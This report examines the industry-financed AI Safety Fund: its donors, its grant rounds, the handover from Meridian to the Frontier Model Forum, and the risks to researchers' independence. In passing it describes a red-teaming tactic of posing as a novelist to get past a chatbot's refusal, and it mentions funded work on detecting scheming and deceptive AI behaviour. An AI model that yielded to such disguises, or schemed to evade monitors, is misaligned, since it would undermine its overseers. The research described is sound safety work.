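# The AI Safety Fund and industry-financed grants for independent safety research

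## What the AI Safety Fund is and who pays for it

The AI Safety Fund pays for research on the safety of advanced AI systems by people who do not work for the companies that build them. Four of those companies, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, set it up in October 2023 with four philanthropic donors. The companies and donors pool their money, and one administrator makes grants to universities, non-profit research groups and small firms under a single set of rules.

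AI companies test their own models and employ safety researchers. But a company has commercial reasons to find its product safe, so regulators, customers and other scientists give more weight to tests by people with no stake in the result. Outside researchers need money for this work, and often need access to models that the companies control. When the companies also supply the money, the researchers' independence depends on the terms of the grant.

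### The October 2023 announcement

The fund launched on 25 October 2023, according to Meridian Prime's *Meridian Partner, Frontier Model Forum, Launches New AI Safety Fund* (2023). Meridian Prime is a name used by the Meridian Institute, the outside non-profit that the donors had chosen to run the grants. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that the same four companies had created earlier that year, published the main announcement, *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund*. It also introduced Meserole, the Forum's first executive director, who came from the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank.

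The four philanthropic partners were the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, a Boston foundation that gives mainly to AI and data projects; the David and Lucile Packard Foundation; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. By April 2024, Schmidt's philanthropic organisation, Schmidt Sciences, had replaced him on the donor list. The rest of the list has stayed the same since.

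The Forum said the fund was needed because industry had advanced AI capabilities quickly over the previous year and academic safety research had to catch up. Grants would go to independent researchers anywhere in the world, at academic institutions, research institutions and startups. The fund's main purpose was to support new ways to evaluate the most capable models and new techniques for red teaming (deliberately trying to make a model misbehave). This work would focus mainly on potentially dangerous capabilities.

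The industry calls these most capable systems frontier models. For its membership rules, the Frontier Model Forum defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms, on ordinary performance tests or tests of high-risk capabilities, every other model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. A model can therefore leave the category once better ones have been in wide use for a year.

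The announcement also linked the fund to voluntary commitments that the companies had signed at the White House earlier in 2023. These included a pledge to make it easier for third parties to discover and report vulnerabilities in the companies' AI systems, and the Forum described the fund as an important part of keeping that pledge. The fund can help with discovery by paying researchers to look for vulnerabilities. Its link to reporting is less clear, because the only disclosure process the Forum described in the announcement was one through which AI companies would share findings about vulnerabilities and dangerous capabilities with each other.

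### The Frontier Model Forum

The Forum is a non-profit under section 501(c)(6) of the US tax code, which covers trade associations and chambers of commerce; charities come under section 501(c)(3). Member companies fund it through fees, and their representatives sit on its board. Each voting member appoints one director, according to the Forum's first tax return, which is available on the data site Siviq. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* lists six directors, one each from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and four of them have "policy" or "affairs" in their job titles. The Forum states that it does not lobby. It is a small organisation. Membership dues brought in $2 million in the year to June 2024, and it reported revenue of $3 million for its 2025 fiscal year. The first tax return shows zero for both donations received and grants paid.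 So the fund's money evidently did not pass through the Forum's accounts in the fund's first months, and the companies' gifts to the fund came on top of their membership fees.

### How large the fund is, and who gave what

At the launch, the Forum said the initial funding was "over $10 million". It has mostly kept that wording, and the fund's page, the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*, still listed "$10 million+" in August 2026. But the Forum's annual report called the fund a $12 million initiative. The two figures are compatible, and later gifts, interest or a more exact count could each explain the difference, but the report includes no breakdown.

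The Forum does not publish each donor's share. It lists the eight donors together, without amounts, in the launch notice, in the annual report and on the fund's page. One donor, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, has published its own share. Its *Foundation awards $66.4 million to advance AI and data solutions* (2023) lists grants to 148 organisations, including $1,000,000 to the Meridian Institute in support of the AI Safety Fund.

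A second share probably came from Tallinn, who gave $1,000,000 to Meridian Prime in 2023. The donation appears in a list of his ten largest that year, which a reader compiled in a comment on *Jaan Tallinn's 2023 Philanthropy Overview* (2024), his report on the discussion site LessWrong. The amount, year and recipient all fit, but the stated purpose is "general support", so some or all of the money may have been for something other than the fund.

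If both gifts did go to the fund, two of the eight donors gave $2 million of the $12 million. The other $10 million would then have come from the four companies, the Packard Foundation and Schmidt. The companies may have given nearly all of that or much less. It is fair to call the fund industry-financed, since the companies founded it and come first in every list of donors, but these figures don't show what fraction of a given grant is company money.

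### What the grants pay for

A few technical terms come up in almost every description of the funded work. The grantees' own projects supply most of the examples.

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that researchers use to score and compare AI models. SecureBio, a group that works on biological risks, used the fund's support to build a benchmark called the Virology Capabilities Test. It has 322 questions about practical problems in laboratory work with viruses, and many include original photographs and microscope images. Developers can run the test on any model that can process text and images, so they can check whether a new model scores higher than their last one.

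The Frontier Model Forum defines red teaming as a structured process of probing AI systems for harmful capabilities, harmful outputs and threats to infrastructure. Testers have no fixed list of questions. One might ask a chatbot how to make a toxin, be refused, and then ask again while posing as a novelist or a chemistry teacher, recording which disguise works. The Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists Faculty AI, a company with a grant to automate this kind of probing for biosecurity risks.

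An uplift study compares people who attempt a task with AI help to people who attempt the same task without it. The difference between the two groups' results is the uplift. The same list includes a project at Morgan State University that compares how people perform in cybersecurity operations with and without AI tools. Such studies take more time and money than benchmarks, but they test whether a model helps people perform better. Benchmarks don't show this, because a model may score well on expert questions and still be of little use to a beginner who does not know what to ask it.

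A request for proposals is a public call in which a funder sets out the research it wants, the sums on offer and the way it will judge applications. In December 2024, for instance, a university office passed one of the fund's calls on to its researchers in UC Santa Cruz's *Open Call Meridian Institute AI Safety Fund Awards* (2024). That call had two subjects, biosecurity and cybersecurity, each with its own document on the research the fund wanted. (The notice has a deadline of 20 January 2024, clearly a slip for 2025.)

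An information hazard review is a check before publication for findings that could help someone cause harm. Nemesys Insights, another grantee, wrote roughly 1,000 prompts for testing what AI models will reveal about bacterial weapons. A good set of such prompts is also a rough guide to the questions an attacker would need to ask. The dataset and the papers about it were still awaiting an information hazard review when the Forum issued its annual report.

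### Four decisions that a funder can control

A funder rarely needs to tell scientists what to conclude in order to influence their research. Influence can come through who sets the questions, who chooses the recipients, who grants access to models and data, and who controls publication. To see how these differ, suppose that several chatbot companies pay for a fund for chatbot safety research.

The companies write the call for proposals, and they ask for research on whether chatbots help people make poisons. A psychologist who wants to study whether chatbots make eating disorders worse would find nothing to apply for. Since she never applies, there is no rejection or any other record of the study she did not do.

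Two teams then apply with equally good plans for the poison study. The year before, one of them embarrassed a company with a report on its product. An employee of that company sits on the selection panel, and the panel picks the other team.

The winning team needs a version of the chatbot without refusal training to test what information it can produce, including what it normally refuses to give. The company agrees to provide one, but only for last year's model, so the team's careful work covers a product that most customers have stopped using.

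Finally, the grant contract gives the funder two months to read the draft. The funder asks the team to delete a table that ranks the companies' products by how much they reveal, because criminals could use it to choose a product. That may be a good reason, but readers cannot judge it because they never see the table.

Safeguards on one of these decisions do little to protect the others. For example, an administrator with no ties to the companies can choose between applicants without the companies' involvement but still work from a list of questions that the companies wrote.

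The launch notice made evaluations and red teaming the fund's primary focus before any call for proposals had gone out, which largely settled what kind of research it would support. The Frontier Model Forum promised that an advisory committee, including independent experts, people experienced in grant-making and experts from AI companies, would help Meridian choose recipients. In an update carried in the Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*, Meridian said it would pay only for research on deployed versions of frontier models and would publish the results on the fund's website. The restriction to deployed models helps independence, because researchers can often study a released model as ordinary customers, without asking the developer for special access. However, it also excludes models that a company has built but not yet released, although a warning would be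 most useful before release.

### Agenda effects and biased results

People who worry about industry money in science are usually thinking of biased results. Company-funded studies favour the company more often than other studies of the same question do. An agenda effect, by contrast, is a change in which questions researchers study. In the invented case, every published study of chatbots and poisons could be accurate, and researchers would still have learned nothing about chatbots and eating disorders.

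Bias and agenda effects call for different evidence. To look for bias, an investigator can collect studies of one question, sort them by funder and compare the conclusions. An agenda effect is harder to establish because nobody can observe the research that would have taken place under other funding. An agenda effect is also not always harmful. The fund's founders said openly that they wanted to draw academics towards a neglected subject, and if the subject was neglected and important, a good funder ought to produce that shift.

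The fund's calls in late 2024 covered biosecurity, cybersecurity, the evaluation of AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) and synthetic content (text, images and sound made by AI). The Forum, which concentrates on severe risks to public safety, also has standing workstreams on biosecurity and cybersecurity. These topics alone are not enough to judge whether the companies influenced the choice. The companies may have steered the fund towards the risks they prefer to discuss, or the donors and their advisers may simply have regarded these as the gravest dangers, as many researchers without company money do.

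### Timeline

- **25 October 2023.** The Forum announces the fund, with Meridian as administrator.
- **20 December 2023.** The McGovern Foundation publishes its $1,000,000 grant.
- **April 2024.** Meridian begins the first round of grants, to researchers it has invited.
- **November 2024.** News of a coming call for proposals appears on the fund's own website.
- **January 2025.** The call closes, according to an earlier version of the fund's page, also titled Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*.
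- **June 2025.** Meridian announces that it will close down, and the Forum takes over the management of the fund.
- **November 2025.** The Forum awards the second round, which brings the total to a little over $9 million.
- **11 December 2025.** The Forum names the 11 recipients of the second round.
- **June 2026.** The Frontier Model Forum's list of updates has no post about the fund later than that of 11 December. The newest post, from 16 February, concerns the sharing of information about threats.
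- **August 2026.** The December announcement is still the latest news on the fund's page. The Forum says there that the remaining money will go to narrowly scoped projects on urgent bottlenecks in safety and security research.

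## The two grant rounds of 2024 and 2025

The fund has made 23 grants in two rounds. Starting in April 2024, Meridian, its first administrator, awarded 12 grants worth $4 million to recipients it had invited. The Forum awarded the other 11, worth a little over $5.2 million, in November 2025. The winners came from more than 100 proposals submitted the previous winter.

### Round one: recipients by invitation

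At the launch in October 2023, the Frontier Model Forum promised a call for proposals "within the next few months", but the first came almost 13 months later. Meridian began instead with researchers it had approached itself, whom its April 2024 notice, published by the Forum, called "solicited grantees". They were to develop new methods for evaluating the capabilities and risks of frontier models.

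Inviting groups is a quick way to start. In early 2024, probably only a few could build a serious test of a model's knowledge of virology, and a new funder could find most of them by asking around. But outsiders cannot see how the groups were chosen. The April notice has no selection criteria, and a qualified team unknown to Meridian could only fill in a form to register its interest and comment on the research agenda.

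Meridian said it would name the recipients on the fund's website in July 2024. The next update on its grant-making came in November 2024. The Frontier Model Forum describes the round in a single sentence of its annual report, saying that $4 million went to 12 recipients for work on biosafety evaluations, methods for addressing dangerous capabilities, and the detection of deceptive behaviour by AI systems.

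Two of the 12 first-round grants went to SecureBio, for a virology benchmark, and Nemesys Insights, for a set of bacterial-weapons prompts. The Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF*, an update from June 2025, describes both projects. The groups had finished this work with the fund's support early in 2025, months before anyone received second-round money, so their grants must have come from the first round. Neither the update nor the annual report names the other ten recipients or gives amounts for individual grants, and the Forum's December 2025 announcement only links to a page on the fund's old website. The average was about $333,000, but individual grants may have varied widely.

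### The three calls for proposals

For round two, Meridian issued two calls on 18 November 2024 and a third on 16 December. In each, it listed research topics as examples and welcomed other proposals in the same field.

**Biosecurity.** Meridian Prime's 2024 request for proposals, *RFP: Biosecurity AI Research*, has six topics, four of which are about measuring danger. One is whether language models could help someone hide work on a biological weapon, for instance by dealing with contract laboratories on their behalf. Another is how much models add to the risk from biodesign tools, which are specialised programs for designing biological molecules. A third is how useful models are as research assistants to someone with harmful aims, and the fourth is whether models know how to get around the controls on dangerous pathogens.

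The other two topics, unlearning and tamper resistance, concern safeguards. Unlearning means removing hazardous knowledge from a model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model behaves. Meridian noted that existing methods usually fail once a user writes adversarial prompts or retrains the model, and it asked for methods that withstand both. Tamper resistance is the related problem of making safeguards that survive changes to open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Researchers need access to the weights for both kinds of work. The donor companies do not release the weights of their strongest models, so in practice an outside team would have had to use weaker models or another developer's.

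**Cybersecurity.** Meridian Prime's *RFP: Cybersecurity AI Research* (2024) has four topics. One is realistic testing of attack skills, such as finding new vulnerabilities, automating multi-stage attacks and adapting existing attack code. Another is uplift studies, for which Meridian set out an unusually demanding design. Participants should represent the relevant backgrounds and skill levels, and researchers should compare AI help with other help, such as ordinary software tools, internet access or an expert coach. These comparisons matter because a chatbot may be much more useful than no help at all but no more useful than a search engine.

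Meridian also asked for tests of how well models carry out phishing and other attacks that rely on deceiving people. These tests were to be designed with psychologists and behavioural scientists. The last topic was methods for forecasting how AI will change the cost and number of cyberattacks.

**AI agents and synthetic media.** Meridian Prime's *RFP: AI Agent Verification and Evaluation* (2024) has five topics and leans more towards building things. Meridian asked for cryptographic identities, which would let a computer system check which agent it is dealing with, and for records that trace who deployed an agent and who has changed it since. The topics also included detecting unexpected behaviour, for example by testing whether an agent behaves consistently over time, and scalable oversight, meaning ways for people, often with AI help, to supervise systems whose output is too large or too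 difficult for a person to check unaided.

The fifth topic was authenticating synthetic media. Developers can mark AI-made images, sound or text with a hidden watermark, or attach signed data about where the content came from. Meridian wanted tests of how well both methods resist removal and forgery.

Two of the calls list relevant literature, naming 15 different works between them, while the cybersecurity call has no reading list. Four of the works came from companies that pay for the fund: an Anthropic paper on scalable oversight, which appears in both lists, two OpenAI papers (one on early warning of AI-aided biological threats, one on the governance of agents), and AutoGen, a Microsoft framework for building applications from several agents. The rest include work by the RAND Corporation, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (a British think tank), academic groups and Apollo Research, which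 later won one of the 11 grants.

This is weak evidence of company influence, because Anthropic and OpenAI had published some of the best-known work on these subjects and a list without it would have looked odd. There is better evidence in the biosecurity and cybersecurity calls, where Meridian linked the term "frontier AI model" to the Forum's definition. The companies' trade body had therefore decided which models counted, even though an outside administrator ran the competition.

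### Terms, eligible models and judging

The main terms were as follows.

| | Biosecurity | Cybersecurity | Agents and synthetic media |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened | 18 November 2024 | 18 November 2024 | 16 December 2024 |
| Deadline | 20 January 2025 | 20 January 2025 | 31 January 2025 |
| Budget per project | $350,000 to $600,000 | $350,000 to $600,000 | At most $500,000 |
| Maximum length | One year | One year | One year |
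| Grants planned | 8 to 10, shared with cybersecurity | 8 to 10, shared with biosecurity | No number given |
| Projects must focus on | Frontier models, their applications, or relevant tools such as biodesign tools | Frontier models and their deployed versions | Frontier models and their deployed versions |

Academic laboratories, non-profits, independent researchers and "mission-driven" companies could apply. Meridian also offered to pass strong applications to other philanthropists if the applicant agreed, which could have helped some of the many teams it turned down.

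The wording on eligible models had loosened since April 2024, when Meridian said it would pay only for research on deployed versions. The biosecurity call drops the word "deployed", and the phrase "frontier AI models and their deployed versions" in the other two calls could be read as including unreleased models. The change probably made little difference, because none of the three calls offers applicants special access to a model or credit to pay for using one, so most would have had to work with what any customer can buy.

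This handicaps research on dangerous capabilities, as a later SecureBio benchmark illustrates. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) gave eight frontier models three tasks that combine biology and programming. One task tests whether an AI agent can disguise a DNA order so that it passes DNA suppliers' safety screening. Three of the eight models refused every attempt, and a fourth refused more than 90% of them. The refusals show that a safeguard works against this particular request, but they leave the tester without a usable score for half the models. The tester therefore can't tell what those models could do for someone who got past the safeguard. Testing a version without refusal training would show this, but only the developer can supply one for a closed model.

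Meridian listed the same eight criteria in each call: impact, feasibility, relevance, peer review, technical qualifications, ethics, equity and accessibility. It gave no weights, so applicants could not tell whether a brilliant plan would make up for a thin record. (It also required compliance with a conflict-of-interest policy and stated that criticism of the donors would not rule an applicant out.)

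For the impact criterion, evaluators considered whether anyone could put the results to practical use. A model's developer is best placed to build safety measures into it, so this criterion probably favoured projects that AI companies would find useful. For technical qualifications, evaluators considered degrees, publications and earlier projects. Meridian said it was open to newcomers with an especially promising and well-defined plan, and suggested that they name experienced advisers.

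The accessibility criterion required applicants to plan for open-source release unless they could justify restricting access because of a risk of harm or a threat to privacy. The ethics criterion, by contrast, required each proposal to include a procedure for handling security-sensitive findings, including unexpected ones.

### The 11 second-round grants

The Frontier Model Forum published the recipients and their project titles on 11 December 2025, without summaries or individual amounts. Sorted by subject, they look like this:

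| Subject | Recipient | Project |
|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | California Institute of Technology | BioSentinel, an AI system for detecting protein-mimetic threats |
| Biosecurity | Faculty AI | Automated red teaming |
| Biosecurity | FutureHouse | Benchmarks for AI-driven design of experiments |
| Biosecurity | SecureBio | Tests of whether AI agents can carry out tasks that could enable large-scale harm |
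| Cybersecurity | Morgan State University | Human performance with and without AI tools |
| Cybersecurity | Nemesys Insights | "ICS" benchmark and uplift study |
| Cybersecurity | University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign | Risks from AI agents that can operate a computer |
| AI agents | Apollo Research | *Building black box scheming monitors for Frontier AI agents* |
| AI agents | Institute for Decentralized AI | Oversight of networks of many agents |
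| AI agents | University of Toronto | The role of sanctions in systems of several agents |
| General | FAR.AI | The "safety-adversary gap" in large language models |

Some of these placements are judgements. SecureBio's title does not mention biology, but the group works on biology, and FutureHouse builds AI systems for biological research. "ICS" most likely stands for industrial control systems, the computers that run power stations and factories. The SecureBio and Illinois projects also concern agents. Moving them to that group would increase it from three projects to five and reduce the other two groups from four to three and from three to two. FAR.AI's project falls outside all three groups in both cases.

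None of the titles concerns synthetic media, although the Forum's annual report lists synthetic content among the risks that the round addresses. Perhaps few good proposals came in on the subject, which was one of five in the shortest call. The evaluators may also have ranked watermarks below weapons and cyberattacks, or one of the agent projects may partly cover synthetic media without mentioning it in the title.

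The project titles also don't mention unlearning or tamper resistance, safeguards that Meridian asked for in the biosecurity call. Seven of the 11 projects measure something, through benchmarks, red teaming or experiments with people. Three more would build tools for detection, monitoring or oversight, and the Toronto project studies how groups of agents behave. The emphasis on measurement fits the Forum's statement in October 2023 that the fund would mainly support evaluations and red teaming. In April 2024 Meridian had given implementing mitigations the same priority as identifying risks, but little in the titles suggests work on mitigations.

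Four of the recipients are universities. The Forum had justified the fund partly on the grounds that academic safety research needed to catch up with industry, but most grants in this round went to specialist non-profits and companies. These groups can often start faster than a university laboratory that must first recruit students, an important advantage when a project may last only a year.

SecureBio and Nemesys Insights won grants in both rounds, so the 23 grants went to at most 21 organisations. The unnamed recipients of round one may include other repeat winners. Funders commonly return to teams that have delivered, but both groups were first funded by invitation, and they entered the open competition with a fund-supported project close to completion, which most other applicants could not show.

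### Averages, odds and what is left

The average second-round grant was about $473,000, about 40% more than the first-round average of $333,000. The Forum counted "over 100" proposals and made 11 grants, so fewer than 11% of proposals succeeded. It has not said how many proposals each call drew, so success rates in biosecurity and cybersecurity may have been quite different.

Meridian had planned eight to ten grants in biosecurity and cybersecurity alone and said it might make more if the proposals were good enough. Seven grants appear from their titles to have gone to those two fields, or eight if FAR.AI's project was funded under one of them. The total was therefore at or below the planned minimum, although the Forum described the proposals as competitive.

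A shortage of money does not seem to be the reason. The two rounds totaled about $9.2 million. If the fund's total size was $12 million, the figure in the annual report, about $2.8 million was left after the second round, enough for about six more grants of average size. Administrative costs, for which the Forum has published no figure, would reduce that amount. If the fund was only slightly larger than the "$10 million+" on its web page, closer to $800,000 was left, enough for fewer than two average grants.

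The annual report's opening letter, by the Forum's executive director, also says that the Forum, through its partnership with the fund, "allocated more than $10m" for research, but the grants in the same report add up to about $9.2 million. "Allocated" may cover money set aside but not yet granted, or the cost of running the competitions. The total may also include research that the Forum pays for directly, such as a laboratory trial it finances with the non-profit Sentinel Bio. For grants from the fund itself, $9.2 million is the better-supported figure.

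### Ten months from deadline to award

Applicants in biosecurity and cybersecurity had nine weeks to write their proposals, then waited about ten months for the money, from the deadline on 20 January 2025 to November. The fund changed administrators during the wait. According to a notice on the AI Safety Fund's website, Meridian was winding down and the Forum would announce the outcome of the recent grant cycle. The handover probably explains part of the delay, but it cannot explain all of it, because almost five months had passed since the deadline when Meridian announced in June that it would close.

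In the ten months between the January 2025 deadline and the awards, Anthropic released Claude 4 and OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. A team that had planned its experiments around the best models available at the deadline had to plan again before it could start. If it then used its full year, it would have finished in about November 2026, nearly two years after it wrote the proposal. The Forum also stops classifying models as frontier as better ones become widespread, so a model could easily lose that status before a project studying it ended.

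Results can become outdated just as quickly after publication. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice (2025)*, a technical report that tested models against risk thresholds, warned that static benchmarks are fundamentally limited in such a fast-moving field because an assessment of whether a model has crossed a threshold could be obsolete within months of publication.

The release of a new model affects some kinds of research more than others. A benchmark with automatic scoring is least affected, because anyone with the questions can run it on next year's model. Uplift studies are affected most, because their results apply only to the model the participants used, and repeating one means recruiting new participants and paying for the whole experiment again.

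Laboratory tests go out of date in much the same way, as *ABC-Bench* shows. A program checks the answers, so the main scores cover models from 2026, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. For one task, Liu and colleagues also tested whether success on a computer carried over to a real laboratory. They had OpenAI's o4-mini-high write the instructions for a liquid-handling robot, which assembled the DNA correctly in all three trials. The model was among the most advanced when they ran the experiment in their borrowed laboratory, but it had long been overtaken when the paper appeared in June 2026.

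Benchmarks also become less useful once models reach the maximum score. On the simulated version of the robot task, two of the eight models scored 100% in every run. The test can still show that a new model matches them, but it can't measure how much better the new model is. A benchmark designed in January 2025 and finished in late 2026 risks having this problem by the time it is released.

The delay also makes it harder to tell what the fund's money added. In 2025, before the Forum made its awards, Anthropic and OpenAI reported results on *ABC-Bench* tasks in their safety documents for Claude 4, ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. SecureBio had therefore begun testing agents on such tasks before it received its second-round grant, whose title describes very similar work. The grant may have let the group go further or faster. A smaller team with no other donor might have dropped its project or moved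 on to something else while waiting, and the list of winners would not show this.

### Grants and results in 2026

The Frontier Model Forum seems to have announced no new grants from the fund in 2026. Its *Publications* page lists papers up to 31 July 2026, including a brief on AI agents and biological tools, a subject close to one in the 2024 biosecurity call. The page has no news of the fund after December 2025 and no results from the 11 projects.

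*ABC-Bench* is the closest to a published result, but it would be wrong to credit it to the fund. Liu and colleagues thank Sentinel Bio, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and "additional collaborator organizations" for funding the work. The AI Safety Fund could be among the unnamed organisations, but the dates make it unlikely that the second-round grant funded the original tasks. The lack of other results by the summer of 2026 does not indicate failure, because projects could run for up to a year and the earliest full-length ones would have ended only in November.

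## The move from an outside administrator to the industry's own body

Meridian, the outside non-profit that ran the fund, wrote the calls for the second round and collected the proposals. In May 2025, with more than 100 proposals awaiting a decision, it announced that it was out of money and would close. The Forum, which AI companies govern, took over the fund and awarded the grants in November.

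### Meridian and its advisers

Meridian was a non-profit consultancy that had worked since 1997 on subjects such as climate, food systems and public health, often as a mediator. It also served as a fiscal sponsor, holding and managing money for projects with no legal entity of their own. Because it did not specialise in AI, it was to get technical advice from the advisory committee of outside and company experts that the Frontier Model Forum had promised at the launch.

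Neither the Forum nor Meridian seems to have published the committee's membership, size or rules, so outsiders can't tell whether the company experts were a minority, whether they had a vote, or whether they saw proposals to test their own employer's products.

The committee's job is also unclear. In its launch notice, Meridian Prime promised an "Advisory Board" to guide the fund's strategy and priorities. The Forum had used almost the same sentence about a board for itself the day before, so Meridian may have copied it and changed the name. In April 2024 Meridian mentioned an advisory committee again, this time to advise on further ways to share the funded work. By the calls of late 2024 it referred only to unnamed "grant evaluators". The pages of the cybersecurity call still have a header from a May 2024 draft of "terms of reference" for some kind of technical review. Meridian had evidently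 begun to write rules for reviewers, but no final version seems to be public.

Even in this period the fund had ties to the companies. Meridian called the Forum its partner and said it would draw on the expertise of the Forum's members. As a consultancy, it also depended on contracts, which gave it a reason to keep its clients happy. But it had its own board and plenty of work unrelated to AI, and nothing public suggests that the companies had a say in appointing its directors.

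### The promise of independence

Meridian Prime wrote in the calls that the fund "is independent of its funders" and that critical views of the funders would not prevent an award. This protected critics from disqualification, but they could still receive low scores. Because Meridian gave its judging criteria no weights, a critic who lost would have had trouble showing why. The promise still had some value, since a rejected applicant could have quoted it in public. The 11 winners also include projects that could produce bad news for the donors, such as SecureBio's tests of AI agents.

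Two other documents would be much more informative about independence. Applicants had to satisfy a conflict-of-interest policy and confirm in advance that they could sign a template grant agreement. Meridian linked to both documents from the calls, but neither file would open at its original address in late 2026, and their terms remain unknown.

The conflict-of-interest policy applied to applicants, but it may or may not have covered company employees who advised on grants or donors who owned shares in an applicant. The grant agreement would show whether the funder could read drafts, delay a paper or block it. Its file name identifies it as the round-two version, so the groups that Meridian invited in 2024 may have signed a different agreement.

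### Meridian's closure

The Forum dates Meridian's announcement to June 2025, but the Meridian Institute (2025) published its closure notice on 12 May. Applicants in biosecurity and cybersecurity had been waiting less than four months by then, so most of their ten-month wait came after the announcement.

Meridian blamed its closure on a shrinking supply of new work and the poor state of funding for American non-profits. Its board chair, Kevin Cavanaugh, said that recent policy shifts had worsened already weak finances. The notice does not connect the closure to the fund or to AI companies. Meridian planned to lay off most of its staff, move some of its projects to other organisations and complete the closure by the end of September.

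An undated notice on the AI Safety Fund's website announced that the Frontier Model Forum would take over. The notice survives in a copy on an unrelated website, but it is probably genuine, because the Forum later confirmed the transfer and announced the results, as the notice had promised. It says the Forum was chosen for its "close connection to leading frontier AI developers" and its ability to match research spending to emerging safety priorities. It does not mention any other candidate. By 13 June the Forum was giving out its own email address, which contained the fund's initials, for questions about its grant-making.

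The Forum also rewrote its page on the fund. The earlier version described the fund as "administered independently by Meridian Prime", but the Forum now says that it manages the fund directly. It still describes the research as independent, but the page, its annual report and its announcement of the winners all omit Meridian's statement that the fund is independent of its funders.

### Who chose the second-round recipients

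Formally, the Frontier Model Forum made the grants, and it wrote in its annual report that it "awarded" them. It is harder to establish who read and ranked the proposals, because the Forum said only that the winners had come through "a rigorous review process" and did not name a reviewer.

The notice on the fund's website promised news of "funding outcomes from the recent grant cycle", which could mean that Meridian's evaluators had already chosen the grantees and the Forum only had to publish their names. But the awards came about five months after the Forum began handling enquiries. That is a long time if the decisions were already made, although transferring the money and contracts could explain much of the delay. The Forum may instead have picked from a shortlist or reviewed everything again.

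Meridian's evaluators had had the proposals since January, so they probably did at least part of the assessment. The Forum must have made the final decision, because it was running the fund when the grants went out and Meridian was due to have closed more than a month earlier. It is unknown whether the Forum's directors voted on the list of grants or saw it beforehand.

### The Forum's board

The annual report has the latest published list of the Forum's directors, with their posts at the member companies:

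| Company | Director | Post |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Nicole Foster | Director of Amazon Web Services Global AI/ML |
| Anthropic | Michael Sellitto | Head of Global Affairs |
| Google DeepMind | Owen Larter | Senior Director and Head of Frontier Policy and Public Affairs |
| Meta | Polina Zvyagina | Director, AI Policy and Governance |
| Microsoft | Natasha Crampton | Vice President and Chief Responsible AI Officer |
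| OpenAI | Sasha Baker | Head of National Security Policy |

None of the six titles is a researcher's, and four are in policy or public affairs. The board may have changed since. In November 2026, the Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* quoted company representatives. Larter, Crampton and Baker still spoke for their companies, but Anthropic's statement came from Sarah Heck, its Head of Public Affairs, and Amazon's from a vice president of security. The Forum did not describe any of them as directors.

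The board also differs from the list of donors. Amazon and Meta each have a director, although they joined the Forum in May 2024, after the fund's launch, and neither is listed among the fund's supporters. The philanthropic donors have no directors because only member companies can appoint them. Amazon and Meta therefore have more formal authority over the fund's manager than the Packard Foundation, which helped pay for the fund.

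The Forum has its own conflict-of-interest policy. According to the tax return on Siviq, directors sign a statement every year that they will comply with it, and some must disclose financial interests and family relationships. These disclosures mainly cover personal gain, but in grant-making the more serious conflict comes from a director's job. Someone who handles public affairs for an AI company has reason to fear a damaging study of its newest model, whether or not they own shares. The return lists four of the board's five voting members as independent, but on this form "independent" means roughly that a director is not paid by the Forum and has no business dealings with it, so an employee of a member company can qualify.

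### The four decisions under the Forum

Meridian's calls allowed proposals outside the listed topics. For the remaining money, the Forum plans only "narrowly-scoped" projects on urgent bottlenecks. It has not said what the bottlenecks are, who will identify them or whether it will hold another open competition. On its earlier page about the fund, the Forum invited researchers to register their interest in future rounds, but the current page has no such invitation. A narrow brief is sensible for the little money left, because a call that drew another 100 proposals for a handful of grants would waste a great deal of applicants' time. But it also means that a funder belonging to the companies defines the research much more closely than it was defined in 2024.

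The final choice of recipients moved from a non-profit with its own board to one whose directors the companies appoint. This is the clearest change, even if Meridian's evaluators did most of the ranking in the second round. Any later grants will have had no such outside involvement unless the Forum has appointed its own reviewers.

There is no record that the move changed researchers' access to models, since the Forum announced no special access with the second-round grants. The Forum could arrange such access much more easily than Meridian could, because the Forum's members control the models. If it did, the researchers would depend on the companies for their tools as well as for part of their money.

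Meridian made its commitments to open publication before the change, and the Forum has published no rules of its own for the fund's grants. The template agreement may still govern the second round, in which case the Forum now holds whatever rights over publication Meridian had reserved for the funder. The Forum has left it to an independent board of biosafety and national security experts to decide whether and when to release results from the laboratory trial it finances with Sentinel Bio, and it could do the same for the fund.

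### Arguments for and against the change

One argument for the new arrangement is that the Forum's staff may hear of a dangerous gap in the research long before a university does. The Forum's members signed an agreement in March 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in their models, and some of this information never becomes public. The Forum could use it to fund the missing study while the results still matter. This is a real advantage, given how quickly models replaced one another during the second round.

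There is also the matter of who else could have taken over. Applicants were already waiting, and Meridian had set itself about four months to wind down. The Forum had followed the fund from the start and had a steady income from membership fees, while Meridian's collapse showed that an administrator can be independent of AI companies and still fail for lack of other work. Doing without an outside contractor should save money too, although neither body has published what it costs to run the fund. (Administration took between 35% and 42% of the Forum's own spending in its last two reported years, but that figure covers a small organisation with many other tasks.)

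The argument against the move concerns the same close connection to developers. The Forum learns about emerging priorities largely from its members, whose products the grantees test. If all six members would rather avoid a subject, such as harm from products that are already profitable, they may never raise it as a priority. Applicants may also censor themselves, because a small research group that hopes for a second grant now knows that its funder answers to people who manage the reputations of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

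None of this is evidence of interference. No public document shows a director choosing, blocking or altering a grant, and the winning projects fit calls that Meridian had written before it closed. But when Meridian ran the fund, a company that wanted to influence a grant would have had to go through an outside organisation, and now it would not. The Forum could restore much of that safeguard by naming outside reviewers, keeping directors out of individual decisions and publishing its grant agreement. The Health Effects Institute, an older research body that car makers and the US government jointly finance, has long used such measures to limit its sponsors' influence.

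### The philanthropic donors' ties to AI companies

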